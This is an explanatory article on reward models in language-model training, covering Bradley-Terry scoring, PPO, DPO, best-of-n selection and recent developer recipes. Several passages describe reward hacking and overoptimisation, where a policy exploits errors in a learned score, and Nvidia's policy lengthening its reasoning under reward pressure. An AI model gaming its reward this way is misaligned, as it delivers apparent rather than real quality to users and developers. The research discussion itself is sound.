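# Reward models used to select outputs and training data instead of serving as the reinforcement learning objective

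## What does a reward model do, and in what ways can it be used?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like that answer. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The network learns to predict these choices from comparisons people make on thousands of prompts. The developer can then use it to score new answers without paying people to read them.

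Reward models became widely known as one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method associated with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model by sampling answers and scoring them with the reward model. In the last step, the score is the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase. Developers can also use the score to choose between answers without any reinforcement learning. For example, they can draw ten answers and show the user the one with the highest score, or keep that answer as a training example. Many developers now use reward models this way, some alongside reinforcement learning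 and some in place of it.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. Such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes a typical procedure. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair of answers in it, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. To build the reward model, developers take an ordinary language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that outputs a single number.

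To turn those numbers into a prediction about people, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

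Suppose the two answers score 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A difference of 3.0 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

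$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the labeller preferred the answer with the score of 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is nearly three times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

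The human preferences that a reward model learns to predict are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When OpenAI trained reward models on preferences from four fifths of its labellers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the new labellers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. The scores therefore generalize fairly well to new people, but they estimate the majority preference among people who often disagree. Each answer also gets only one score, so if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they attend to different qualities each time, the scores can't reproduce all three preferences.

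### Scores from different prompts

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a request for a condolence letter score 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to a request for a proof score 5.0 and 4.0. Subtracting 10 from both proof scores would leave the loss and every predicted preference unchanged. The training data therefore does not determine whether the better proof, at 5.0, answers its prompt better than the better letter, at 2.0, answers its own.

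Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities. Developers usually shift the scores after training. OpenAI, for instance, set the average score of its human-written demonstrations to zero. But this shifts every score by the same constant, so it doesn't remove an offset that varies from prompt to prompt. The offsets in a real network may vary fairly little, since the same weights process every prompt, but the loss doesn't enforce this. Anyone who compares raw scores across prompts is therefore assuming it.

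### LLM judges and verifiers

An LLM judge, a general language model instructed to grade or compare answers, does similar work to a reward model. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt that contains a question and two answers. It includes instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignore the order and length of the answers, and write a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. A developer can change a judge's criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria are stored in its weights and changing them requires training on new comparisons.

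A reward model can nonetheless be a better grader for its size than a general model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 84.1 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading general model, used as a judge. Most of the benchmark's tests require the grader to pick the one good answer out of four. Gemini did better on mathematics, scoring 89.8 against the reward model's 77.6. Both systems date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about which kind of grader is better now.

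A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing an arithmetic answer with a known solution. A few lines of code are enough to check an instruction such as "answer without the letter u". Verifiers are attractive because they don't need a model of human preferences, but most requests can't be checked this way.

The boundary is less clear when the check is itself a trained model, which is best called a learned verifier. Lambert describes the common type, the outcome reward model. Developers label each solution as correct or incorrect and train the network to output the probability of correctness. Because each solution gets its own label, the output in principle has the same meaning across prompts, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. If a developer instead pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, the result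 is an ordinary reward model, and training determines only the differences between its scores.

### The score as an objective

In the original use, the language model that generates the answers is called the policy, and it is trained with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with better-than-expected scores more likely. PPO makes these changes in small steps, keeping the policy close to its previous version at each step. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained a summarising model this way. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation.

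Small steps can still add up to a long journey, so developers also penalise the total distance from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

For each answer sampled from the new policy $\pi$, we divide its probability under $\pi$ by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the reference policy gives two answers half the time each and the new policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. It is 0.69 nats if the new policy always gives the first answer, and zero if the two policies behave identically.

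PPO then maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty accrues token by token. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

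The best possible policy under this objective is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one, a form that Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and their scores are again 2.0 and 1.0. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the first answer about 22,000 times as often as the second, which is a problem if the reward model is wrong about the two answers.

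### When the score is wrong

The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score, and the gold reward is the quality the developer really wants. The two can diverge. Suppose a call centre manager wants customers' problems solved (the gold reward) but pays staff for short calls (the proxy reward), because call length is easy to measure. At first, staff stop rambling, so calls get shorter and more customers get help. Then staff discover that they can make calls even shorter by hanging up. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining a high proxy reward through errors in the measure rather than through better work. Overoptimisation is the range in which calls keep getting shorter while fewer problems get solved.

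Much of the literature, including *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), uses the last two terms as synonyms. The distinction is useful because errors can inflate the score well before quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the mildest case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer whose proxy reward is one point higher is on average half a point better. Half of the apparent gain is due to noise, but optimising the proxy harder never makes the answers worse on average. Overoptimisation requires errors that dominate at extreme scores.

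Outside experiments, nobody can look up the gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and could then score any answer with both the gold model and a proxy. Aouad and colleagues used the same design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This design makes gold rewards easy to obtain, but it treats the gold model's errors as correct. The experiments therefore measure how far one model diverges from another and can't detect flaws the two share. A verifier is a more reliable gold standard for tasks that allow one.

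### Four ways to choose

The InstructGPT paper is famous for its use of PPO, but OpenAI also used the paper's reward model to decide which version of its imitation-trained model to keep. Two of the researchers held a contest to write the best introductory text for prompting GPT-3, and used the reward model's score to choose the winner. Four ways of using reward models for selection have since become common.

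The simplest is best-of-n. The policy draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning the developer also draws several answers per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring ones, but then trains a model on them as if a person had written them as demonstrations. Meta did this for Llama 2 and Llama 3. (The names are slippery: Gao and colleagues use "rejection sampling" for best-of-n.)

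A third use is to build preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to work from human labels without a separate reward model, but developers later used reward models to supply the labels. The fourth use is data filtering, where the developer scores the examples in an existing dataset, often one written by other language models, and removes those with low scores before training.

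Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can restore the original behavior by turning it off. The other three uses do change the weights, but only through later training on the examples the reward model selects. The reward model is not used during that training.

The four uses also differ in how comparable the scores must be. Best-of-n and preference pairs compare answers to the same prompt, which Bradley-Terry training supports. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does too, as long as the developer keeps the best answer to each prompt. A filter with one cut-off for a whole dataset compares answers to different prompts, such as the letter and the proof. If the reward model scores all proofs high, the filter will keep bad proofs and discard good letters, even when the model ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

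PPO generates new answers from each updated policy and scores them. Over many updates, it can produce answers that the reference policy would almost never have written, if the reward model scores them highly. One round of selection cannot do this, because it only picks from answers that a model or person has already produced.

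## Why did developers move reward models out of the reinforcement learning loop?

Developers have used reward models to choose answers for nearly as long as they have used them for reinforcement learning. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-n on summaries and called it "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". They also had labellers compare some best-of-8 summaries with ones from a PPO policy, and trained a later reward model on those comparisons. But best-of-n was a minor part of the paper, which became known for its use of PPO.

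Four years later, Meta built Llama 3 with selection and DPO instead of PPO. Other recipes then brought back reinforcement learning with rewards from verifiers, and by late 2025 some developers were again training against learned reward models. Developers had moved reward models out of the loop partly for cost and stability and partly for quality. The evidence is much clearer for cost than for quality.

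### An early contest between selection and PPO

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and optimised against it using either PPO or best-of-64, which sampled 64 answers from the imitation-trained model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to ordinary answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the PPO answers. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, these results imply that people would prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61% of the time.

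Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 had an advantage over PPO partly because it did 64 times as much work on each question. They give three other possible reasons. Web browsing suits repeated attempts, because each attempt can visit different pages and the reward model scores the answer in light of what the search found. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation-trained and best-of-n models, so PPO may have exploited its errors more easily. Finally, PPO has settings that need tuning, unlike best-of-n.

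Combining PPO with best-of-n worked little better than best-of-n alone, possibly because PPO makes a policy's answers more alike and so leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Best-of-64 is expensive for a popular product because the developer must generate 64 answers every time a user asks a question, whereas a model trained with PPO generates one. Nakano and colleagues found PPO somewhat useful when they had less computing power available for answering. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a compromise in which the developer generates the extra answers during training and teaches the model to produce the highest-scoring ones directly.

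### How Meta trained Llama 3

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is the clearest case of a large developer moving reward models out of the reinforcement learning loop. After pre-training the largest model, which had 405 billion parameters, Meta ran six rounds of the same procedure on it.

At the start of each round, annotators talked to the models, compared two answers at each turn and recorded how strongly they preferred one. They could also edit the better answer, which produced a ranking of three: edited, chosen, rejected. Meta trained a reward model on all the preferences it had collected so far, leaving out pairs whose answers were about equally good.

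For each prompt, Meta then sampled 10 to 30 answers, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these answers, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. Meta then trained the model with DPO, mainly on the newest human preferences, because these compared answers from models similar to the one being trained. The improved model helped produce the answers for the next round.

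Meta also used the reward model to filter examples. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama model used as a judge gave it the maximum score. The two ratings often differed, and Meta found that accepting examples that met either criterion caught the most good examples in an internal test.

Meta trained a reward model for Llama 3 to choose among up to 30 answers to each prompt. The reward model influenced Llama 3 only through the examples it selected. People, not the reward model, labeled the DPO pairs.

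Meta also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. IFEval uses code to check whether an answer obeys instructions like a minimum word count. Meta gave no figures with this statement, so it is unclear how large the difference was or how much effort Meta put into tuning PPO.

### What the loop costs

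The claim about compute is plausible because PPO normally uses four networks during training: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model. The value model predicts the score an answer will get, and PPO compares the actual score with that prediction. PPO also needs new answers from the current policy throughout training, and these are slow to generate because language models write one token at a time. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, point out that DPO needs neither the value model nor the new answers. DPO does need the reference policy, but its training pairs are fixed, so a developer can compute the reference probabilities once and store them.

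Selection still requires many new answers, but the developer can generate them all before training starts, using the same kind of software that serves users. Meta more than doubled the speed of this step for Llama 3 by managing memory better. Generating answers in advance also gives the developer a dataset to inspect. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data, and it removed or rebalanced these examples before training. PPO learns from answers soon after the policy generates them, so the developer has no finished dataset to clean and has to change the reward or filter answers during training instead.

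PPO also has a reputation for being hard to run, and some evidence supports this. Ivison and colleagues found that the results depended on careful tuning of $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, though a larger reward model made them less sensitive to it.

But DPO has stability problems of its own. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO got worse with longer training, so for a summarisation task it gives DPO's result after 100,000 samples, while PPO trained on 300,000. To stabilise DPO for Llama 3, Meta excluded formatting tokens from the loss because it suspected they made answers repeat themselves or stop abruptly. It also added an imitation term that keeps the chosen answers likely. Without such a term, DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, as long as the rejected answer's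 probability falls further.

### Which method produces better models?

Ivison and colleagues compared the quality of models trained with DPO and PPO in a controlled experiment. For each of five datasets of preference pairs, they trained one copy of Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with DPO and another with PPO. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs. They tested all the models on 11 benchmarks. PPO produced the better model on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points out of 100, with an average gain of 0.7 points.

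The results vary a lot by skill. PPO beat DPO at coding on every dataset, by an average of 2.9 points. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that lead comes from one dataset of votes by visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, where the DPO model scored 67.3 and the PPO model 79.4. The two methods were about equal on safety on the other four datasets. PPO did worse on truthfulness, by an average of 2.5 points.

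The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Among the DPO models, the best of the five datasets beat the worst by 6.3 points, nine times the average gap between PPO and DPO. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by spending it on preference data than on running PPO.

PPO kept its lead when Ivison and colleagues switched to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. DPO scored 64.1, compared with 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with a reward model of 70 billion parameters. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better here, but the scores show the opposite.)

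In another experiment by Ivison and colleagues, a larger reward model made far more difference when it selected answers than when it served as the training objective. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same pairs and used each for both best-of-16 and PPO. With best-of-16, the smaller reward model improved average performance by 5.8 points and the larger one by 10.3. With PPO, replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one added only 0.6 points, mostly because of a jump in school mathematics. The comparison is rough because the best-of-16 average covers fewer benchmarks.

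Ivison's results contradict Meta's less directly than they might seem to, because the two trained DPO on different kinds of answers. Ivison's five datasets were ready-made, with answers mostly from other models or from people, while Meta's newest pairs came from recent versions of Llama 3. Ivison and colleagues cite a study in which DPO did poorly when trained on answers unlike the starting model's, while PPO and a version of DPO with fresher answers did better. PPO always trains on fresh answers from the model being trained. Some of its lead may therefore come from the source of the answers, which a developer can change without using reinforcement learning.

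In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) found that running PPO on their Polish language model, against a Polish reward model they had trained, gave no better results than DPO. They settled on DPO-Positive, a variant that penalizes the model for making the preferred answer less likely than it was under the reference policy.

To prepare 72,000 preference pairs, the team used scoring models built on Llama 70B and Mixtral 8x22B to rate each answer from 0 to 10. It discarded pairs whose scores were less than two points apart and swapped the labels if the rejected answer had the higher score. People then reviewed the remaining pairs. The result is weak evidence about PPO in general, because the team gives no scores for its PPO run and was mainly trying to teach a preferred style, such as good use of headings and bullet points. But it suggests that a team can build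 a reward model and a PPO pipeline and get no extra benefit from them.

Saving compute is therefore the best-supported reason for the move. Meta and the Bielik team preferred DPO on quality but published no figures with their claims, while PPO had a small lead in the controlled comparison. That lead might justify PPO's extra compute for a model with 13 billion parameters, but the extra compute is harder to justify at 405 billion, where each additional network and generated answer requires much more of it.

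### Reinforcement learning returns with verifiers

Developers still use reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) both come from the Allen Institute for AI, which also took part in the PPO comparison. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes their recipes as having the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage brings back the reinforcement learning loop, with a verifier in place of the reward model.

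This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that PPO beat DPO most consistently on coding. Code is easy to verify with unit tests. A verifier can also have gaps, for example if the tests miss a bug, but it hasn't learned to give higher scores to answers that are long or sound confident.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave the best overall performance, ahead of reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO stage didn't depend on a conventional reward model. In 125,000 of the preference pairs, the chosen answer came from a stronger model than the rejected one, and an LLM judge labelled another 125,000.

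### Reward models that write before they score

Some requests, such as one for a condolence letter, have no answer that a verifier can check. For these, some developers have put learned reward models back into the loop in a different form, the generative reward model. This is a language model that writes an assessment of the answers before it scores them.

Nvidia used one for Nemotron 3 Nano. As *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes it, the reward model reads a conversation and two possible answers, and reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking from 1, if the first answer is far better, to 6, if the second is. An LLM judge could follow the same instructions, but Nvidia trained this model specifically to match preference data. The training was itself reinforcement learning, with the reward

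$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1} - G_{h1}| - |P_{h2} - G_{h2}| - |P_r - G_r|.$$

$P$ stands for the model's predictions and $G$ for the correct values in the data. The subscripts $h1$ and $h2$ mark the two helpfulness scores, and $r$ marks the ranking. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the model is off by one point on one helpfulness score and by one point on the ranking, its reward is $-2$.

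To train the policy, Nvidia sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. Each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other, which helps because models that compare answers can favour one for its position. An answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from the two comparisons. The ranking breaks ties, so if two answers both score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first gets 5.5 and the second 2.5.

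Nvidia chose this design because earlier studies claim that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. In Nvidia's own results, the reward model improved on answer-comparison benchmarks as training went on. This is encouraging, but those benchmarks don't test whether a policy can exploit the reward model after thousands of updates.

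Nvidia found that, as a side effect, the policy's responses rapidly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. Nvidia distinguishes this from reward hacking because the reward model receives only the final answer, and the policy was reasoning for longer to get better rewards, not padding its answers. Nvidia added bonuses for responses that were short relative to others for the same prompt, which reduced verbosity by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

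Nvidia then gave the reward model a larger role. Nemotron 3 Nano trained against it in one stage, between two stages with other rewards. The report on the next model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes using a generative reward model alongside verifiers throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, and again in a separate stage near the end. This reward model follows written principles, which let Nvidia guide the policy's behavior on subjects such as safety. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes reinforcement learning with the reward model from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia had trained that reward model with a penalty on its reasoning to save tokens.

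*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more radical change. DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number, partly because they need so much human annotation. Simple verifiers score the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, DeepSeek prepares data with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), and a generative reward model grades the policy's answers. The policy itself acts as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it both to write answers and to judge them. The company says that this produces robust scores from only a small set of human annotations.

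Using one network as both policy and judge removes the need for a separate one, and the judge improves along with the policy. But the judge also shares the policy's errors. If the network has learned a false claim, it may include the claim in its answer and then give the answer full marks. Rubrics can limit this problem where they specify what a correct answer must contain, but they help less with errors that nobody anticipated.

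Reinforcement learning also takes less compute than it did. Nvidia and DeepSeek both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. This average replaces the value model, a separate network that PPO needs. One of the original arguments for DPO is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, although generating new answers during training still takes a lot of compute.

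The table shows where five recipes from 2025 and 2026 get their rewards, with examples of how their developers select or filter data.

| Model | Source of the reward in reinforcement learning | Examples of data selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B v2 (Ociepa and colleagues) | None in the final recipe, which uses DPO-Positive | Scoring models built on Llama 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, followed by human review |
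| *Olmo 3* | Verifiable rewards, including for mathematics, code and instruction following | An LLM judge for some preference pairs; a strong and a weak model for others |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Verifiers; LLM judges for long documents and complex instructions; a generative reward model | An LLM judge for science examples; rules against malformed or repetitive examples |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Verifiers, including software tests; rubrics; a generative reward model | LLM judges and rule-based checks for examples of tool use |
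| *DeepSeek-V4* | Verifiers; a generative reward model with rubrics | Filters against auto-generated and templated web text in pre-training |

None of these models gets its reinforcement learning reward from a Bradley-Terry reward model. LLM judges and rules also do much of the data selection in the right-hand column, so developers now use alternatives to the kind of reward model that chose Llama 3's training examples. Five recipes from four developers can't establish an industry-wide pattern, and adding the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families could change these findings.

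A conventional reward model still has one practical advantage for selection, which is that it can score each answer once, without writing anything, and a developer can then sort any number of answers by score. Nvidia's generative reward model has to write an assessment for every pair it compares, which takes a lot of computation when there are 64 answers to choose from and a user is waiting.

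## How does best-of-n selection work, and how far does it move a model's outputs?

Best-of-n shows the user the highest-scoring of n independent answers. The policy stays the same, but the distribution of answers the user sees changes. A short calculation gives the new distribution, so a developer can estimate how far best-of-n will move the outputs before running it.

### The distribution of the winning answer

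Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a single answer from the reference policy scores $s$ or less, and suppose for now that no two answers get the same score. The best of n answers scores $s$ or less only if all n of them do. Because the draws are independent, this happens with probability $F(s)^n$. For example, a single answer has a 90% chance of scoring below the 90th percentile, but the best of 16 has only a 19% chance.

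The rest of the calculation is easier if we replace each score with its percentile, $u = F(s)$. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over the percentiles from 0 to 1. The winner's percentile has cumulative distribution $u^n$ and density $nu^{n-1}$, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. With n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely, and a median-scoring answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

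The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the answers that win:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the integral equals $-1/n$.

A similar argument gives the probability that the winner outscores one fresh answer from the same policy. The n candidates and the fresh answer make n + 1 answers, each equally likely to have the highest score, so the winner has the higher score with probability $n/(n+1)$.

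| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring one fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.83 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The distance grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n. Going from 16 to 64 answers quadruples the work but adds only 1.34 nats and 4.4 percentage points. Moving a policy by 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, however high the reward model scores it.

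The percentages in the table are based on the reward model's own scores, and people prefer the selected outputs less often. In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred best-of-64 answers to ordinary ones 68% of the time, although the formula implies that the best-of-64 answers scored higher about 98% of the time. Part of this gap comes from disagreement among people, and part from the reward model's errors, which can eventually make the selected answers worse as n grows.

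### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers have treated it as exact. The derivation above assumes that every draw gets a different score, but language models often give the same answer twice.

The paper's simplest example is a model that gives two answers equally often. However many answers we draw, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so its divergence from the original model can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, keeps growing with n and reaches 5.91 nats at n = 1000.

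Now suppose the better answer has a probability of only 0.1. Best-of-16 misses it only if all 16 draws do, which happens with probability $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19. It therefore returns the better answer 81% of the time, and the divergence is

$$0.81 \log\frac{0.81}{0.1} + 0.19 \log\frac{0.19}{0.9} \approx 1.42 \text{ nats},$$

compared with 1.83 by the formula. More samples could never take it past $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. The win rate of $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound too, because the two sides can now tie. If a tie counts as half a win, best-of-16 beats a fresh answer 86% of the time here, not 94%.

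The formula is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 16 and $\delta$ = 0.00001, that is less than 0.005 nats. Most requests for an essay should meet this condition, but "What is the capital of France?" does not. When they tested that prompt on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already substantially wrong at around 20 samples.

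A developer can't list every possible answer to measure the true divergence, but can look up the probability $\varepsilon$ that the reference policy gave to the answer best-of-n returned. The average of

$$\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

over many runs is also an upper bound on the divergence. For common answers it levels off near $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as it should. For rare answers it approaches $\log n$, which is almost one nat too high, so Beirami and colleagues propose a refined version that corrects this. They haven't proved that the refined estimate never falls below the true divergence on average, but it held up in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

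This correction favours best-of-n. Researchers often compare methods by the reward or win rate they achieve at a given divergence. Those who used the formula overestimated best-of-n's divergence, so the method was at least as good as it looked in their graphs.

### Comparison with the target of reinforcement learning

The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody can sample from it directly, because choosing each token correctly would require the scores of every possible way to continue the answer. Reinforcement learning instead trains a new policy to approximate the tilted one.

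The tilted policy depends on the size of an answer's score, while best-of-n depends only on its rank. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers, with scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, and produces the highest-scoring one least often. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilted policy that has the same divergence, 0.42 nats.

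| | Score 0.016 | Score 0.164 | Score 0.820 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 0.24 |
| Tilted policy | 47% | 19% | 34% | 0.32 |

Best-of-4 returns the middle-scoring answer half the time because that answer outranks the most common one, even though it scores only slightly higher. The tilted policy puts that probability on the best answer instead, which gives a higher average score while moving the model's outputs equally far.

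Best-of-n looks much better when we measure success by win rate, which also depends only on rank. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with three possible answers, which gives the worst 30% of the time, the middle one 60% and the best 10%. Best-of-4 has a 71.7% win rate against a fresh answer from this model, and no policy with the same divergence can do better than about 72.4%. They also cite several experiments in which best-of-n had a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning.

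The measure that matters depends on how far the developer trusts the scores. If a large gap between two scores reflects a large difference in quality, best-of-n ignores useful information by using only the ranking. But if an error gives a bad answer a score of 50 when good answers score about 2, the tilted policy will favour the bad answer enormously, while best-of-n will treat it like any other top-ranked answer and make it at most n times as likely.

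Soft best-of-n is a compromise between the two. It draws and scores n answers as before, but then picks one at random, choosing answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, soft best-of-n returns the first answer 53% of the time, each of the middle two 20% of the time and the last 7% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always returns the first, like ordinary best-of-n. At very large $\beta$, it picks evenly among the four, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy.

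With enough samples, soft best-of-n reproduces the tilted policy for the same $\beta$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\beta)/n$. About 27 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats at $\beta = 1$, but the same guarantee takes about 550,000 samples at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer can therefore imitate mild reinforcement learning without training the model, but imitating strong optimisation may take an impractical number of samples.

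Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, Best-of-Poisson, with one setting instead of two. It is best-of-n with a random number of answers, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are percentiles, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted policy with the same average score. A developer can change the Poisson average for each request, whereas reinforcement learning would need a new policy for each value of $\beta$.

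### Answers the model never samples

Selection can only return an answer that the policy has sampled. If each sampled answer has a 0.001 probability of being a correct proof, a set of 16 answers contains one 1.6% of the time, and a set of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 answers. Even a perfect reward model can't improve on these rates, because the remaining sets contain no correct proof to select.

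Best-of-n gets more out of abilities a model already has. It samples from the same reference policy every time, whereas each reinforcement learning update changes what the policy samples next.

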